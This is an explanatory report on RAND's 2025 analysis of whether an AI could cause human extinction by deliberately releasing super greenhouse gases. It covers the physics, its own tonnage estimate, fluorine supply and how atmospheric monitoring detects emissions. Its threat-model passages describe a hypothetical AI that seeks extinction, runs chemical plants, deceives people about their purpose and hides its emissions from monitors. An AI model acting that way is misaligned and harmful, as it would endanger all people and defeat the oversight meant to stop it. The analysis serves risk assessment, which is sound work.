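# RAND's 2025 analysis of deliberate global warming as a way for AI to cause human extinction

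## What was believed about warming and extinction, and what RAND set out to test

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They concluded that some people would survive ordinary global warming even if AI sped it up, but that deliberately releasing far more potent industrial gases could make the whole Earth too hot to live on. They called this "a true extinction threat" (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025), but acknowledged that AI's role was unclear.

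Researchers had rarely considered deliberate warming. Climate researchers studied warming as a side effect of burning fuel, and people who studied geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, mostly had cooling in mind. RAND's own researchers had treated warming and geoengineering in these ways in a long assessment of global catastrophes six months earlier.

### Greenhouse gases and geoengineering

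Greenhouse gases let sunlight through but absorb some of the heat the Earth gives off. Adding more of them changes the planet's energy balance. Scientists call the size of this change radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. When the forcing is positive, the Earth takes in more energy than it loses and warms until the two are equal again. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels causes most of the warming today. The average temperature in 2024 was 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 average, according to the Global Challenges Foundation (2025), citing the World Meteorological Organization.

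Global warming potential (GWP) is the standard measure of how much a tonne of a gas warms the planet compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. Scientists calculate it by adding up the radiative forcing that a tonne of the gas exerts over a fixed period, usually 100 years, and dividing by the total for a tonne of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide therefore has a GWP of 1, and a tonne of a gas with a 100-year GWP of 10,000 exerts as much forcing over a century as 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A gas's GWP depends on how strongly it absorbs heat and on its atmospheric lifetime, which is how long it stays in the air before natural processes remove most of it. Some gases last for thousands of years, and a 100-year GWP leaves out the warming they cause after the first century. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon were concerned with super greenhouse gases, which absorb heat strongly and have long atmospheric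 lifetimes. These are industrial compounds that usually contain fluorine and warm the planet thousands of times more per tonne than carbon dioxide.

Geoengineering has nearly always meant trying to cool the Earth, not warm it. According to RAND's *Manipulating the Climate*, it was one of the few solutions on offer when Lyndon Johnson received the first presidential briefing on climate change in 1965. Later proposals included dropping billions of white balls into the oceans and hanging reflective mesh between the Earth and the Sun. The version researchers now discuss most is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spray fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight.

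There is little research on the dangers of geoengineering, and it follows the same assumption. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a book chapter on aerosol injection, found only limited attempts to analyse the technique's threats systematically. The chapter treats it as a remedy for warming that might do more harm than the warming itself. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025), in *Geoengineering*, warned of new ecological and security threats, again from schemes meant to help. The best-known danger is "termination shock". Reflective particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while the greenhouse gases remain, so if the spraying stops, the suppressed warming arrives rapidly. Four climate scientists, including Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann, repeated that warning in June 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026).

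A cooling scheme becomes dangerous when its operators stop. In the RAND scenario of malicious geoengineering, stopping would bring little relief, because the long-lived warming gases already released would stay in the air for centuries.

### Warming as an extinction risk before 2025

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the worst risks facing the country and the world. The two agencies turned to a research centre that RAND runs. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), RAND's earlier assessment, reviewed the literature on six of these risks: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

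The argument about warming depends on the Act's distinction between global catastrophic and existential risks. A global catastrophic risk could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", while an existential risk could end in human extinction. An event that killed 99 percent of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but about 80 million people would still be alive. Some researchers define extinction as zero people, others as any population below a threshold such as 5,000. Willis and colleagues also considered it possible that the collapse of civilization could lead to extinction, since survivors who had lost their institutions could no longer protect themselves from threats such as asteroids or unsecured dangerous materials.

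Benjamin Lee Preston and Kristin Van Abel formed the assessment's climate team. Their chapter uses figures from the United Nations Environment Programme and puts the chance that warming this century will exceed 4°C at less than 1 percent (one table in the chapter says 1 percent). It gives a 37 percent chance of warming between 2.0 and 2.5°C, 36 percent for 2.5 to 3.0°C, and 19 percent for 3.0 to 4.0°C. These odds assume current policies and the pledges made under the Paris Agreement, so they don't measure how much someone could warm the planet on purpose.

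The researchers associated warming above 4°C with "potentially catastrophic outcomes". Heat stress could make large regions uninhabitable unless people adapted. But they doubted that even this would be a catastrophe for the species as a whole. They took a threshold from earlier work, the death of a quarter of humanity, or about two billion people today, and found no published study suggesting a single event of that size. Gradual deaths would also fall short of the threshold. One projection they cite has climate change causing 529,000 deaths a year by 2050; a century at that rate would total about 53 million, under 3 percent of the threshold. Overall, they judged that projected warming had a "low, but not zero, probability" of threatening civilization or human existence. They also noted that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate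 science, did not identify warming as an existential risk to humanity in its special report on 1.5°C.

The quarter-of-humanity threshold comes from *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper in which Luke Kemp and colleagues argued for taking extinction more seriously. Kemp told reporters that climate change has played a role in every mass extinction, according to ScienceBlog's *Climate change potential to end humanity dangerously underexplored*. On this view, heat could also kill indirectly, through financial crises, wars and new diseases, and these could hinder recovery from some other disaster. Kemp also pointed to the "fat tail" of temperature projections, the unlikely but extreme outcomes. Willis and colleagues describe the same tail. The best estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of greenhouse gases from their preindustrial level, is 3°C, but the uncertainty range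 extends past 5°C.

The two camps agreed on much of the physics but disagreed about how to interpret a gap in the research. Willis and colleagues treated the absence of any study showing mass death on the required scale as evidence against the risk. Kemp objected that hardly anyone had done the studies. The book chapter *Existential Change* gives his objection some support. It reports that, according to analyses of the wording of IPCC reports, warming of 3°C and above gets less attention than its likelihood warrants. An absence of findings is weak evidence against the risk when few people have looked, but it isn't evidence for extinction either. Before 2025, the case for warming as an extinction risk rested mostly on chains of knock-on events that nobody could assign odds to.

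Neither side of this dispute considered deliberate heating. The 2024 climate chapter names four pathways to global catastrophe, none of them deliberate: a surge in fossil fuel use, a climate more sensitive than expected, lower tipping points, and cascading effects. The chapter presents geoengineering as a possible treatment, by removing carbon dioxide or reflecting sunlight. The assessment mentions deliberate warming elsewhere, also as a treatment. Its "theoretical, untested" responses to a supervolcano include injecting greenhouse agents into the stratosphere, presumably to offset the cold that follows a great eruption.

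### AI as an amplifier

Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop made up the assessment's AI team. The chapter on AI starts from the premise that AI, unlike an asteroid or a virus, has no physical effect of its own but can make other dangers worse, including climate change. That could happen if a malicious person used AI to cause a catastrophe, or if people gave AI influence over important systems and its goals did not match theirs.

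The chapter's environmental examples are mostly of the second sort. A system built to maximize farm output might speed up deforestation if its designers had put no value on forests. Another might choose sites for mines without regard to the damage. Another example is the electricity that AI consumes. On balance, the researchers thought AI about as likely as humans to cause a global environmental catastrophe, a likelihood they said "seems high as it is". At a RAND panel on AI risk, Benjamin Boudreaux, another contributor to the assessment, connected the two more loosely, comparing AI to climate change as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe".

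The chapter only briefly discusses the more dramatic possibility of an AI far more capable than people and outside their control. The researchers were sceptical, seeing no compelling evidence that such a takeover could occur within 30 years. They left open the question of what the AI would have to do to cause a global catastrophe if a takeover did occur, and they considered existing answers to be thought exercises without much evidence behind them.

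### The hypothesis and the attempt to break it

The 2025 project took up nearly the same question, with a partly overlapping team. Lathrop had worked on the AI side of the earlier assessment and Moon on its nuclear side, but neither of its climate specialists is an author of the 2025 report. Lathrop's other recent work, according to RAND's *Emily Lathrop — Publications*, deals with robotics, drones, military AI and the security of AI in biology. Lathrop and Moon wrote the report with Vermeer, a physical scientist who proposed the project and has been the main person speaking about it publicly.

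In a one-sentence statement in 2023, hundreds of AI researchers ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Vermeer and colleagues were doubtful, and Vermeer explained their reasoning in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article published as the report came out. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because they supposed that humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for any tool an AI might use to wipe them out.

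The RAND team then tried to disprove the hypothesis that no such scenario exists. They looked for a counterexample in three areas where people commonly see a danger of extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. One good counterexample would refute the hypothesis, but finding none in these areas would not prove it, because there might be a fatal scenario that nobody had examined. Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that an AI already in control would have many other means and no deadline. The Sociable calls the exercise a wargame, but Vermeer describes an analysis on paper, in which the team worked out in detail how an AI might exploit each danger and what would stand in its way.

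The team narrowed the inquiry further by counting only the death of every human being as extinction, so a collapse with survivors did not qualify. This standard is stricter than that of the 2024 assessment, which mainly covered catastrophe in the wider sense. The team did concede that a small group of survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster and might die out later as a result.

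They also asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether one would try or how likely an attempt was. Forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, but Vermeer, writing in Scientific American, doubts that such figures help anyone make policy. The 2024 assessment was cautious about probabilities for similar reasons, describing the risk from AI as "deeply uncertain". Limiting the question to capability makes the work more tractable, because researchers can look up the yield of a warhead or the potency of a gas but not the motives of a future machine. It also means that a finding of "possible" doesn't indicate how likely extinction is.

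RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, so the nuclear case did not refute its hypothesis. Even detonating the world's whole stockpile of more than 12,000 warheads would most likely leave survivors. RAND could not rule out extinction by pathogens, though a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and an AI would have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

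An AI that accelerated ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because people would move to wherever they could still live, if necessary to the poles. A large enough release of super greenhouse gases, which Vermeer puts at a few hundred million tonnes, would leave them nowhere to go. The authors called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It was only potential because the hypothesis was about AI, and enough gas would do the same harm whoever released it. For the scenario to be an AI threat, an AI would have to have extinction as its goal, produce chemicals on a vast scale, hide what it was doing and keep going as the humans who maintained it died. The authors thought none of that could happen by accident, which sets the scenario well apart from the careless farming and mining systems of the year before.

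## How much gas it would take to make the Earth uninhabitable

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that it would take "a few hundred megatons" of super greenhouse gases to make the Earth uninhabitable, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year. A megaton is a million tonnes, and the world makes somewhat over 400 million tonnes of plastic annually, so the claim comes to roughly 300 or 400 megatons. The article doesn't name a gas or give the temperature at which the Earth would become uninhabitable. The passages that The Sociable quotes from the RAND report give no tonnage either, and refer only to "gases with extreme global warming potential" and "uninhabitable temperatures". Published measurements of individual gases still allow a rough check.

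To cause extinction, a release of greenhouse gases would have to make even the polar regions too hot for people to survive, and keep them that hot for longer than anyone could hold out. Industry already makes gases whose potency and persistence are well established, but it is much less certain whether a few hundred megatons would be enough.

### Why carbon dioxide leaves refuges

Carbon dioxide has less effect per tonne as it builds up. It absorbs heat most strongly at wavelengths around 15 micrometres, and the air already holds enough of it to block nearly all the radiation there. Extra carbon dioxide absorbs mainly at the edges of that band, where its effect is weaker, so each doubling of the concentration adds about the same radiative forcing. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put this at roughly 3.9 watts per square metre. Going from 800 to 1,600 parts per million takes twice as much gas as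 going from 400 to 800 and warms the planet by about the same amount.

The supply of carbon is also limited. Some researchers assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes remained in fossil fuels, mostly as coal. The report *Climate change and longtermism* argues that people could burn much less than that, even in a worst case. An AI that accelerated ordinary emissions would run into both limits.

### Why fluorinated gases are so potent

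The ground gives off most of its heat at wavelengths around 10 micrometres. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb little between about 8 and 12 micrometres, a range called the atmospheric window, so much of this heat escapes straight to space. Many fluorinated gases absorb heat in this window. Seager, Petkowski and colleagues (2023), in *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases*, attribute the potency of sulfur hexafluoride and nitrogen trifluoride to their strong absorption between 9 and 12 micrometres.

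A small amount of gas traps far more heat if it absorbs wavelengths that the atmosphere otherwise lets through than if it absorbs wavelengths that are already almost completely blocked. The difference shows in a gas's radiative efficiency, which is the forcing it adds per extra part per billion in the air. Baldo's *Sulfur Hexafluoride*, a short study of a gas used in particle accelerators, gives 0.52 watts per square metre for sulfur hexafluoride and 0.000014 for carbon dioxide, so a molecule of the first is about 37,000 times as strong as a molecule of the second. The same study gives sulfur hexafluoride a lower GWP of 22,800, because GWP compares equal masses and a molecule of sulfur hexafluoride weighs more than three times as much as one of carbon dioxide. Its longer atmospheric lifetime offsets part of that reduction.

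Few natural processes remove these gases from the air. The University of Bristol's *Sulphur hexafluoride, SF6* explains that the bonds between sulphur and fluorine are hard to break and that the six fluorine atoms shield the sulphur from other molecules. A reaction with water would release energy but is probably too slow to matter. SF6 also barely dissolves in water, so rain doesn't wash it out. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), many fluorinated gases disappear only when sunlight destroys them in the upper atmosphere.

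*Artificial Greenhouse Gases as Exoplanet Technosignatures* (Schwieterman, Fauchez and colleagues, 2024) compiles published figures for several of these gases. Sulfur hexafluoride has a 100-year GWP of 23,500 and an atmospheric lifetime of about 1,000 years. Hexafluoroethane has a GWP of around 10,000. It is a perfluorocarbon, one of a class of carbon-fluorine compounds with lifetimes of about 2,000 to 50,000 years. For comparison, methane has a GWP of about 28 and a lifetime of around 10 years, according to Dwortzan's *China-based emissions of three potent climate-warming greenhouse gases spiked in past decade*.

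The gases' lifetimes are less certain than their potencies. Baldo cites estimates for sulfur hexafluoride from 800 to 3,200 years, and Seager and colleagues warn that chemists may not know all the ways the gas breaks down. If the figure of 1,000 years is right, about nine-tenths of a release would remain in the air after a century, and more than a third after a millennium.

Trifluoromethyl sulfur pentafluoride, a by-product of the electronics industry, is a more potent greenhouse gas than sulfur hexafluoride. Scientists reported it in the stratosphere in 2000. Physical chemists called it a "super" greenhouse gas, according to RSC Education's *CF3SF5*.

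### A rough check on the tonnage

The following estimate is this report's own, not RAND's. It assumes that someone releases 300 megatons of sulfur hexafluoride and that the gas mixes evenly through the atmosphere.

Releasing 300 megatons of sulfur hexafluoride would raise its concentration in the atmosphere to about 12 parts per billion, roughly a thousand times today's level of about 11 parts per trillion. A mole of the gas (a mole is a fixed number of molecules) weighs 146 grams, so 300 megatons is about 2.05 × 10¹² moles. The atmosphere contains about 1.78 × 10²⁰ moles of air.

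Multiplying 11.6 by Baldo's radiative efficiency of 0.52 gives a forcing of 6.0 watts per square metre. The IPCC's 2021 assessment has a slightly higher efficiency, 0.567, which gives 6.6. Climate sensitivity converts this into a temperature:

warming = climate sensitivity × (forcing from the gas ÷ forcing from doubled carbon dioxide)

Assuming a climate sensitivity of 3°C and a forcing of 3.9 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide, the warming would be between 4.6 and 5.0°C, on top of the roughly 1.5°C that has already occurred. Because the oceans absorb heat slowly, the full warming would take many decades or centuries to arrive.

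Measured by GWP over a century, 300 megatons of sulfur hexafluoride would exert about as much forcing as 7 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which contain 1.9 trillion tonnes of carbon. That is less than half of the 5 trillion tonnes some researchers once thought remained in the ground. The comparison is loose, because each added tonne of carbon dioxide has less effect than the last, but it puts the low end of RAND's range among the extreme fossil fuel scenarios that climate researchers have considered.

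### Heat tolerance and the poles

Five degrees of extra warming would be a catastrophe. Working out whether it could kill everyone requires knowing how much heat a person can survive and where the coolest places would be.

People shed heat mainly by sweating, which works badly in humid air. Physiologists therefore use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a damp cloth, which combines heat and humidity. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, the body can no longer lose the heat it produces, and even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated that some places would begin to pass this limit with about 7°C of global warming, and that with 11 to 12°C the affected regions would include most of the places where people now live. In later laboratory tests at Pennsylvania State University, young, healthy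 adults began to overheat at wet-bulb temperatures nearer 31°C, so heat would become dangerous before the wet-bulb temperature reached 35°C.

On these figures, 300 megatons would warm the planet almost enough to make the first regions lethal to anyone outdoors without cooling. The poles would still be far from lethal heat. The South Pole averages about −28°C even in midsummer. Arctic coasts are a few degrees above freezing in July. The Arctic warms several times faster than the world as a whole, but even 20°C of extra heat there would give those coasts summers like those people now live through in the subtropics.

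The distant past also suggests that polar regions could stay habitable on a much hotter Earth. About 50 million years ago, the Earth was more than 10°C warmer than in the nineteenth century, and relatives of alligators and tapirs lived on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian high Arctic. Making the South Pole uninhabitably hot in summer would take about 60°C of local warming.

Survivors at the poles would have more trouble with food than with heat. They would face months of darkness, poor soils and, in Antarctica, an ice sheet that would take centuries or millennia to melt. Farming elsewhere might collapse, and a small population could die out from causes other than overheating. But Vermeer claims that the release would leave "no environmental niche" at all, and 5°C of warming doesn't obviously do that. The low end of "a few hundred megatons" looks like enough to cause a global catastrophe, but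 not extinction without further assumptions.

### Assumptions that would change the result

Vermeer's comparison with plastic suggests that it would be hard to get much more warming by releasing more gas. A more sensitive climate would make a larger difference. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, a book chapter, gives the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity as 2.5 to 4°C, and values of 5°C or more remain possible. The table shows the same calculation for both tonnages, using the higher radiative efficiency.

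| Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | Warming from 300 megatons | Warming from 400 megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 4.2°C | 5.6°C |
| 3°C | 5.0°C | 6.7°C |
| 4°C | 6.7°C | 9.0°C |
| 5°C | 8.4°C | 11.2°C |

The worst combination in the table would make much of the inhabited world deadly in summer, but the climate would resemble the one in which alligators lived in the Arctic.

The calculation also assumes that each extra watt per square metre causes the same amount of warming however hot the planet becomes, which may be wrong. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* describes "tipping cascades", in which one abrupt change in the climate or an ecosystem sets off others. Losing clouds might cause a larger jump in temperature. In 2019 Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated the low clouds that shade subtropical oceans, and found that they broke up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200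 parts per million, adding some 8°C of warming. Releasing 300 megatons of sulfur hexafluoride, on top of today's carbon dioxide, would produce the same forcing as 1,200 to 1,400 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If the clouds broke up, total warming from the release could reach 13°C. The simulation covered a single patch of cloud with a simplified version of the surrounding climate, so it shows only that this could happen. Even 13°C of warming would probably leave cool ground near the poles.

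The estimated forcing of 6.6 watts per square metre is more likely to be too high than too low, because it ignores saturation. It assumes that every part per billion of sulfur hexafluoride adds as much forcing as the last, which holds while the gas is scarce. But the gas absorbs mainly in a narrow band near 10.7 micrometres. At a thousand times today's concentration, the centre of that band would probably be close to opaque, and more gas would add forcing mainly at the edges, as carbon dioxide does now. The assumption certainly fails at larger amounts. At one part per million, it would give a forcing of about 570 watts per square metre, more than twice the heat the Earth radiates to space.

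A mixture of gases that absorb at different wavelengths would saturate at a higher total concentration than any one of them alone, and Vermeer refers to "chemicals" in the plural. It's hard to tell whether the RAND team allowed for saturation or assumed a stronger response from the climate without knowing which gases they had in mind or how hot they thought the Earth would have to become.

### Evidence from Mars and the search for alien industry

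Some planetary scientists have studied whether people could use the same gases to warm Mars. Others have studied them because they think an alien civilization might have warmed a planet this way, and that telescopes could detect the result. Their work is an independent check because neither group set out to test an extinction scenario.

Schwieterman and colleagues simulated the light from Earth-like planets whose air contained 1, 10 or 100 parts per million of five fluorinated gases, and the results confirm that these gases absorb heat very strongly. At one part per million, sulfur hexafluoride and two of the perfluorocarbons produced absorption features in the planet's heat spectrum at least as deep as ozone's. The James Webb Space Telescope could detect three of the gases together, at one part per million each, after observing the planet cross its star about 25 times.

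But the quantities in these studies are far larger than RAND's. Schwieterman and colleagues suggest that about one part per million or more would substantially affect the climate of a planet with an atmosphere as dense as the Earth's. On Earth, one part per million of sulfur hexafluoride would weigh some 26,000 megatons, at least 65 times the amount in Vermeer's article. They took their range of concentrations from earlier work on Mars and ran no climate model of their own. They accept that far smaller amounts, a few parts per trillion, already contribute to global warming.

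The earlier Mars work also shows diminishing returns. It found that 1 part per million of these gases would warm a Mars-like planet by about 1°C, and 100 parts per million would warm it by about 40°C.

According to *Terraforming Mars* (Turyshev, 2026), raising the average temperature of Mars from about −63°C to between −23°C and freezing would require direct heating of about 100 watts per square metre, or a greenhouse effect of comparable strength. The paper cites an estimate that doing this with perfluorocarbons might take 100,000 megatons of fluorine. The 300 megatons of sulfur hexafluoride in the estimate above contain about 235 megatons of fluorine, less than 1/400 as much, and the Earth has more than three times the surface area of Mars.

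Mars is harder to heat than the Earth because it gets less than half as much sunlight and its thin, dry air provides little of the extra warming that water vapour adds here. The ratio of 400 therefore doesn't apply directly to the Earth, but it does suggest that warming of tens of degrees, about enough to eliminate the polar refuges, would take much more than a few hundred megatons.

Researchers can't yet determine the amount of gas needed with a full climate calculation. Besides absorbing heat from the ground, some greenhouse gases absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere, which partly offsets the warming below. Schwieterman and colleagues point out that laboratory measurements of these fluorinated gases don't cover wavelengths shorter than 1.5 micrometres, so researchers don't know how much visible and ultraviolet sunlight a large quantity of them would absorb.

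## Whether the gases could be made and the effort hidden

Industry has never made anything close to a few hundred megatons of super greenhouse gas, and even that amount may not be enough to kill everyone. According to The Sociable, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon listed three things an AI would need, at minimum, for this route. It would have to orchestrate chemical manufacturing on a large scale, and hide its intent, its actions and their effects. It would also need extinction as its objective, because nobody could carry out geoengineering on this scale by accident.

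The RAND team argues that the actor would have to intend harm because the release would need to stay secret. A company that released enormous quantities of a gas through carelessness would have no reason to hide it, so other people would presumably notice and stop it. Only an actor who meant harm would conceal the release for long enough. The argument therefore depends on how easily people could detect such a release and whether they could then end it.

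RAND also gives four requirements that apply to nuclear weapons and pathogens as well as to gases. An AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to keep operating without human maintainers. In malicious geoengineering, the physical systems are chemical plants and their supply chains, and the AI would have to deceive people about both the plants' purpose and their effect on the climate.

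The three minimum capabilities don't include an AI's ability to survive without people to maintain it. This may be because the gases, once released, would heat the Earth for centuries with no further effort, whereas an AI using a pathogen would still have to reach isolated communities. But an AI using the gases could rely on human maintainers only if it released all the gas before society collapsed. Production would probably take decades, and warming would begin long before it finished, so mines, ports and power stations might fail while the gas plants still needed them. In Scientific American, Vermeer says an AI would need to be able to survive without maintainers whichever route it took, because it would have to take further action even after society began to collapse.

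Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of the four would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, "perhaps even unintentionally". His claim that extinction could not happen by accident covers only the act itself, not how an AI might come to attempt it.

### Fluorine and the pace of production

Vermeer's comparison with plastic shows the rough mass involved but makes the task look easier than it is. Plastic is made mainly from oil and gas, and industry extracts billions of tonnes of these every year. Super greenhouse gases require fluorine, which is in much smaller supply.

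The world emits about 10,000 tonnes of sulfur hexafluoride a year, much of it from electrical equipment insulated with the gas. At that rate, emitting 300 megatons would take 30,000 years. Manufacturers make more than is emitted, since equipment holds some of the gas for decades, but not enough to make 300 megatons feasible at current production rates.

Most industrial fluorine starts as fluorspar, a mineral made of calcium fluoride. Londono (2026), in *Fluorspar*, the US Geological Survey's yearly summary of the market, puts world mine output in 2025 at 10 million tonnes, of which China produced 6 million. Fluorspar is about 49 percent fluorine by mass and sulfur hexafluoride about 78 percent, so the fluorspar needed for 300 megatons of the gas is roughly:

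300 million tonnes × 0.78 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 480 million tonnes

The fluorspar needed would take 48 years to produce at the present rate. This assumes that the plants waste nothing and that nobody else gets any fluorspar, though makers of refrigerants, aluminium and steel depend on it. Switching to a perfluorocarbon wouldn't help, because those gases contain at least as much fluorine per tonne. Hexafluoroethane, for example, is 83 percent fluorine.

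The 480 million tonnes of fluorspar required also exceeds the world's reserves, which Londono gives as 330 million tonnes. Reserves are only the deposits that companies could mine profitably today, so they don't set a physical limit. Phosphate rock, the raw material for most phosphate fertilizer, holds far more fluorine. World reserves of it contain the equivalent of about 5 billion tonnes of fluorspar, ten times the amount needed. But the fluorine is dilute, so extracting enough would mean processing some 7 billion tonnes of rock, or about 30 years of phosphate mining at the present rate. Companies now recover little of this fluorine. In 2025, three American plants together recovered the equivalent of 73,000 tonnes of fluorspar.

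The Earth has enough fluorine, but the difficulty is extracting and using it fast enough. Turyshev treats terraforming Mars the same way, dividing the total mass of material by the time available to find the rate industry would have to sustain. The table does this calculation for 300 megatons of sulfur hexafluoride on Earth.

| Years of production | Gas per year | Multiple of present SF6 emissions | Fluorspar per year, as a multiple of 2025 output |
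|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 megatons | 3,000 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 10 megatons | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 6 megatons | 600 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3 megatons | 300 | 0.5 |

A ten-year programme looks out of reach for any industry resembling today's. One mine that opened in 2025 in Xinjiang, China, is expected to produce 300,000 tonnes of fluorspar a year. Even an actor who took all current output would need nearly 130 more mines of that size, along with chemical plants to match. A programme of 30 or 50 years would need less fluorspar each year, but somebody would have to keep it running and secret for a generation or more. Raising the target to 400 megatons adds a third to every figure for gas and fluorspar in the table.

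People would also have a good chance of noticing the demand for fluorspar before anyone measured the gases in the air. Londono reports that China's fluorspar imports rose by 48 percent in the first half of 2025, to 856,000 tonnes, whereas a 30-year programme would consume about 8 million tonnes every six months. At $470 a tonne, the average price of American imports of the purer grade in 2025, the fluorspar alone would cost about $225 billion over the 30 years, and demand on this scale would raise the price.

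### How air samples reveal emissions

Scientists don't have to inspect a factory to know roughly how much of a gas the world is emitting. Monitoring networks measure its concentration at stations far from industry, where the air is well mixed. They combine the trend with an estimate of how quickly natural processes destroy the gas:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + yearly natural removal

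Scientists can calculate emissions of CFC-11, for example, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, from how quickly its concentration in the air falls. Natural processes remove about 2 percent of the gas each year, according to the Associated Press (2018), so a slower fall means that emissions are continuing.

The calculation is simpler for sulfur hexafluoride, because hardly any of it breaks down and almost everything people emit stays in the air. One part per trillion across the whole atmosphere weighs about 26,000 tonnes, so present emissions of 10,000 tonnes a year raise the concentration by about 0.4 parts per trillion annually. Emissions of 10 megatons a year would raise it by almost 390 parts per trillion annually, from a starting point of about 11. At that rate, it would take less than two weeks to double the amount now in the air.

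A global average doesn't show where a gas came from. To locate the source, researchers need stations close enough to catch its plumes, taking measurements many times a day. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains that researchers use computer models and weather data to simulate how plumes travel, then compare the results with the measured concentrations. They can then estimate how much each region within range emitted.

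### The CFC-11 case

The best-known test of this system involved CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer. Countries agreed to end its production by 2010 under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the layer. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators kept leaking the gas, but scientists expected those emissions to decline.

Instead, CFC-11 emissions rose. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues' *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) put the increase since 2012 at about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or roughly a quarter. The gas's concentration in the atmosphere was still falling, but more slowly than expected. The researchers' more detailed simulations indicated that changes in the stratosphere could account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. They still concluded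 that emissions had risen, and that the pattern suggested unreported new production. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist not involved in the work, called it "rogue production" in an interview with the Associated Press.

A year later, Rigby and colleagues traced part of the increase to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), using measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, they rose from about 6,400 to 13,400 tonnes a year, which explained 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The rest could have come from places that no station was close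 enough to observe.

Evidence from China's foam industry supported this. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had investigated the industry after the 2018 finding and reported widespread illegal use of CFC-11, as described in its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. It tested foam from three Chinese companies and found the gas in every sample, according to Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). China was still disputing the evidence in June 2019.

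By then emissions were already falling. The global total dropped by about 18,000 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly its 2008–2012 average, and eastern China's emissions returned to their pre-2013 level. Scientists had detected a small treaty breach by measuring the atmosphere, and most of the unreported production seems to have stopped within about a year of the news.

The release that RAND describes would be much easier to detect than the rise in CFC-11. Releasing 300 megatons over 30 years means 10 megatons a year, about 770 times that rise. Scientists took years to identify the CFC-11 increase because it was a modest addition to an existing leak. Sulfur hexafluoride emissions at a thousand times the normal rate would leave no such doubt. Of the three things an AI would have to obscure, the effects of its actions look by far the hardest to hide, at least while people still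 run the monitoring stations and trust the readings.

### Noticing and stopping

Detection doesn't always lead to action. The CFC-11 episode ended well partly because a treaty already banned production and the Chinese government had authority over the factories. Even so, the unreported production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 held in foam and equipment, and that gas will leak out for decades.

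Researchers have had less success tracing other emissions. Emissions of HCFC-141b, another ozone-depleting gas used in foam, rose between 2017 and 2021 although reported production had fallen. The researchers couldn't find the source of the increase, and the regions that stations monitor well accounted for only about 30 percent of global emissions in 2020, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. A release hundreds of times larger would be easier to trace, but gaps in coverage could still delay the search.

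China's emissions of dichloromethane, an industrial solvent, grew from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019, mainly in the east of the country, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. Researchers knew where the gas was coming from, but the Montreal Protocol doesn't regulate it, so the treaty didn't require anyone to reduce the emissions.

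Even under a treaty, a gap between reported and actual emissions can last for years, as it has with HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that is an unwanted by-product of making a common refrigerant. Countries have agreed to destroy it as far as practicable. Emissions from eastern China fell from about 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, but the amount in the air still implies more emissions worldwide than countries report.

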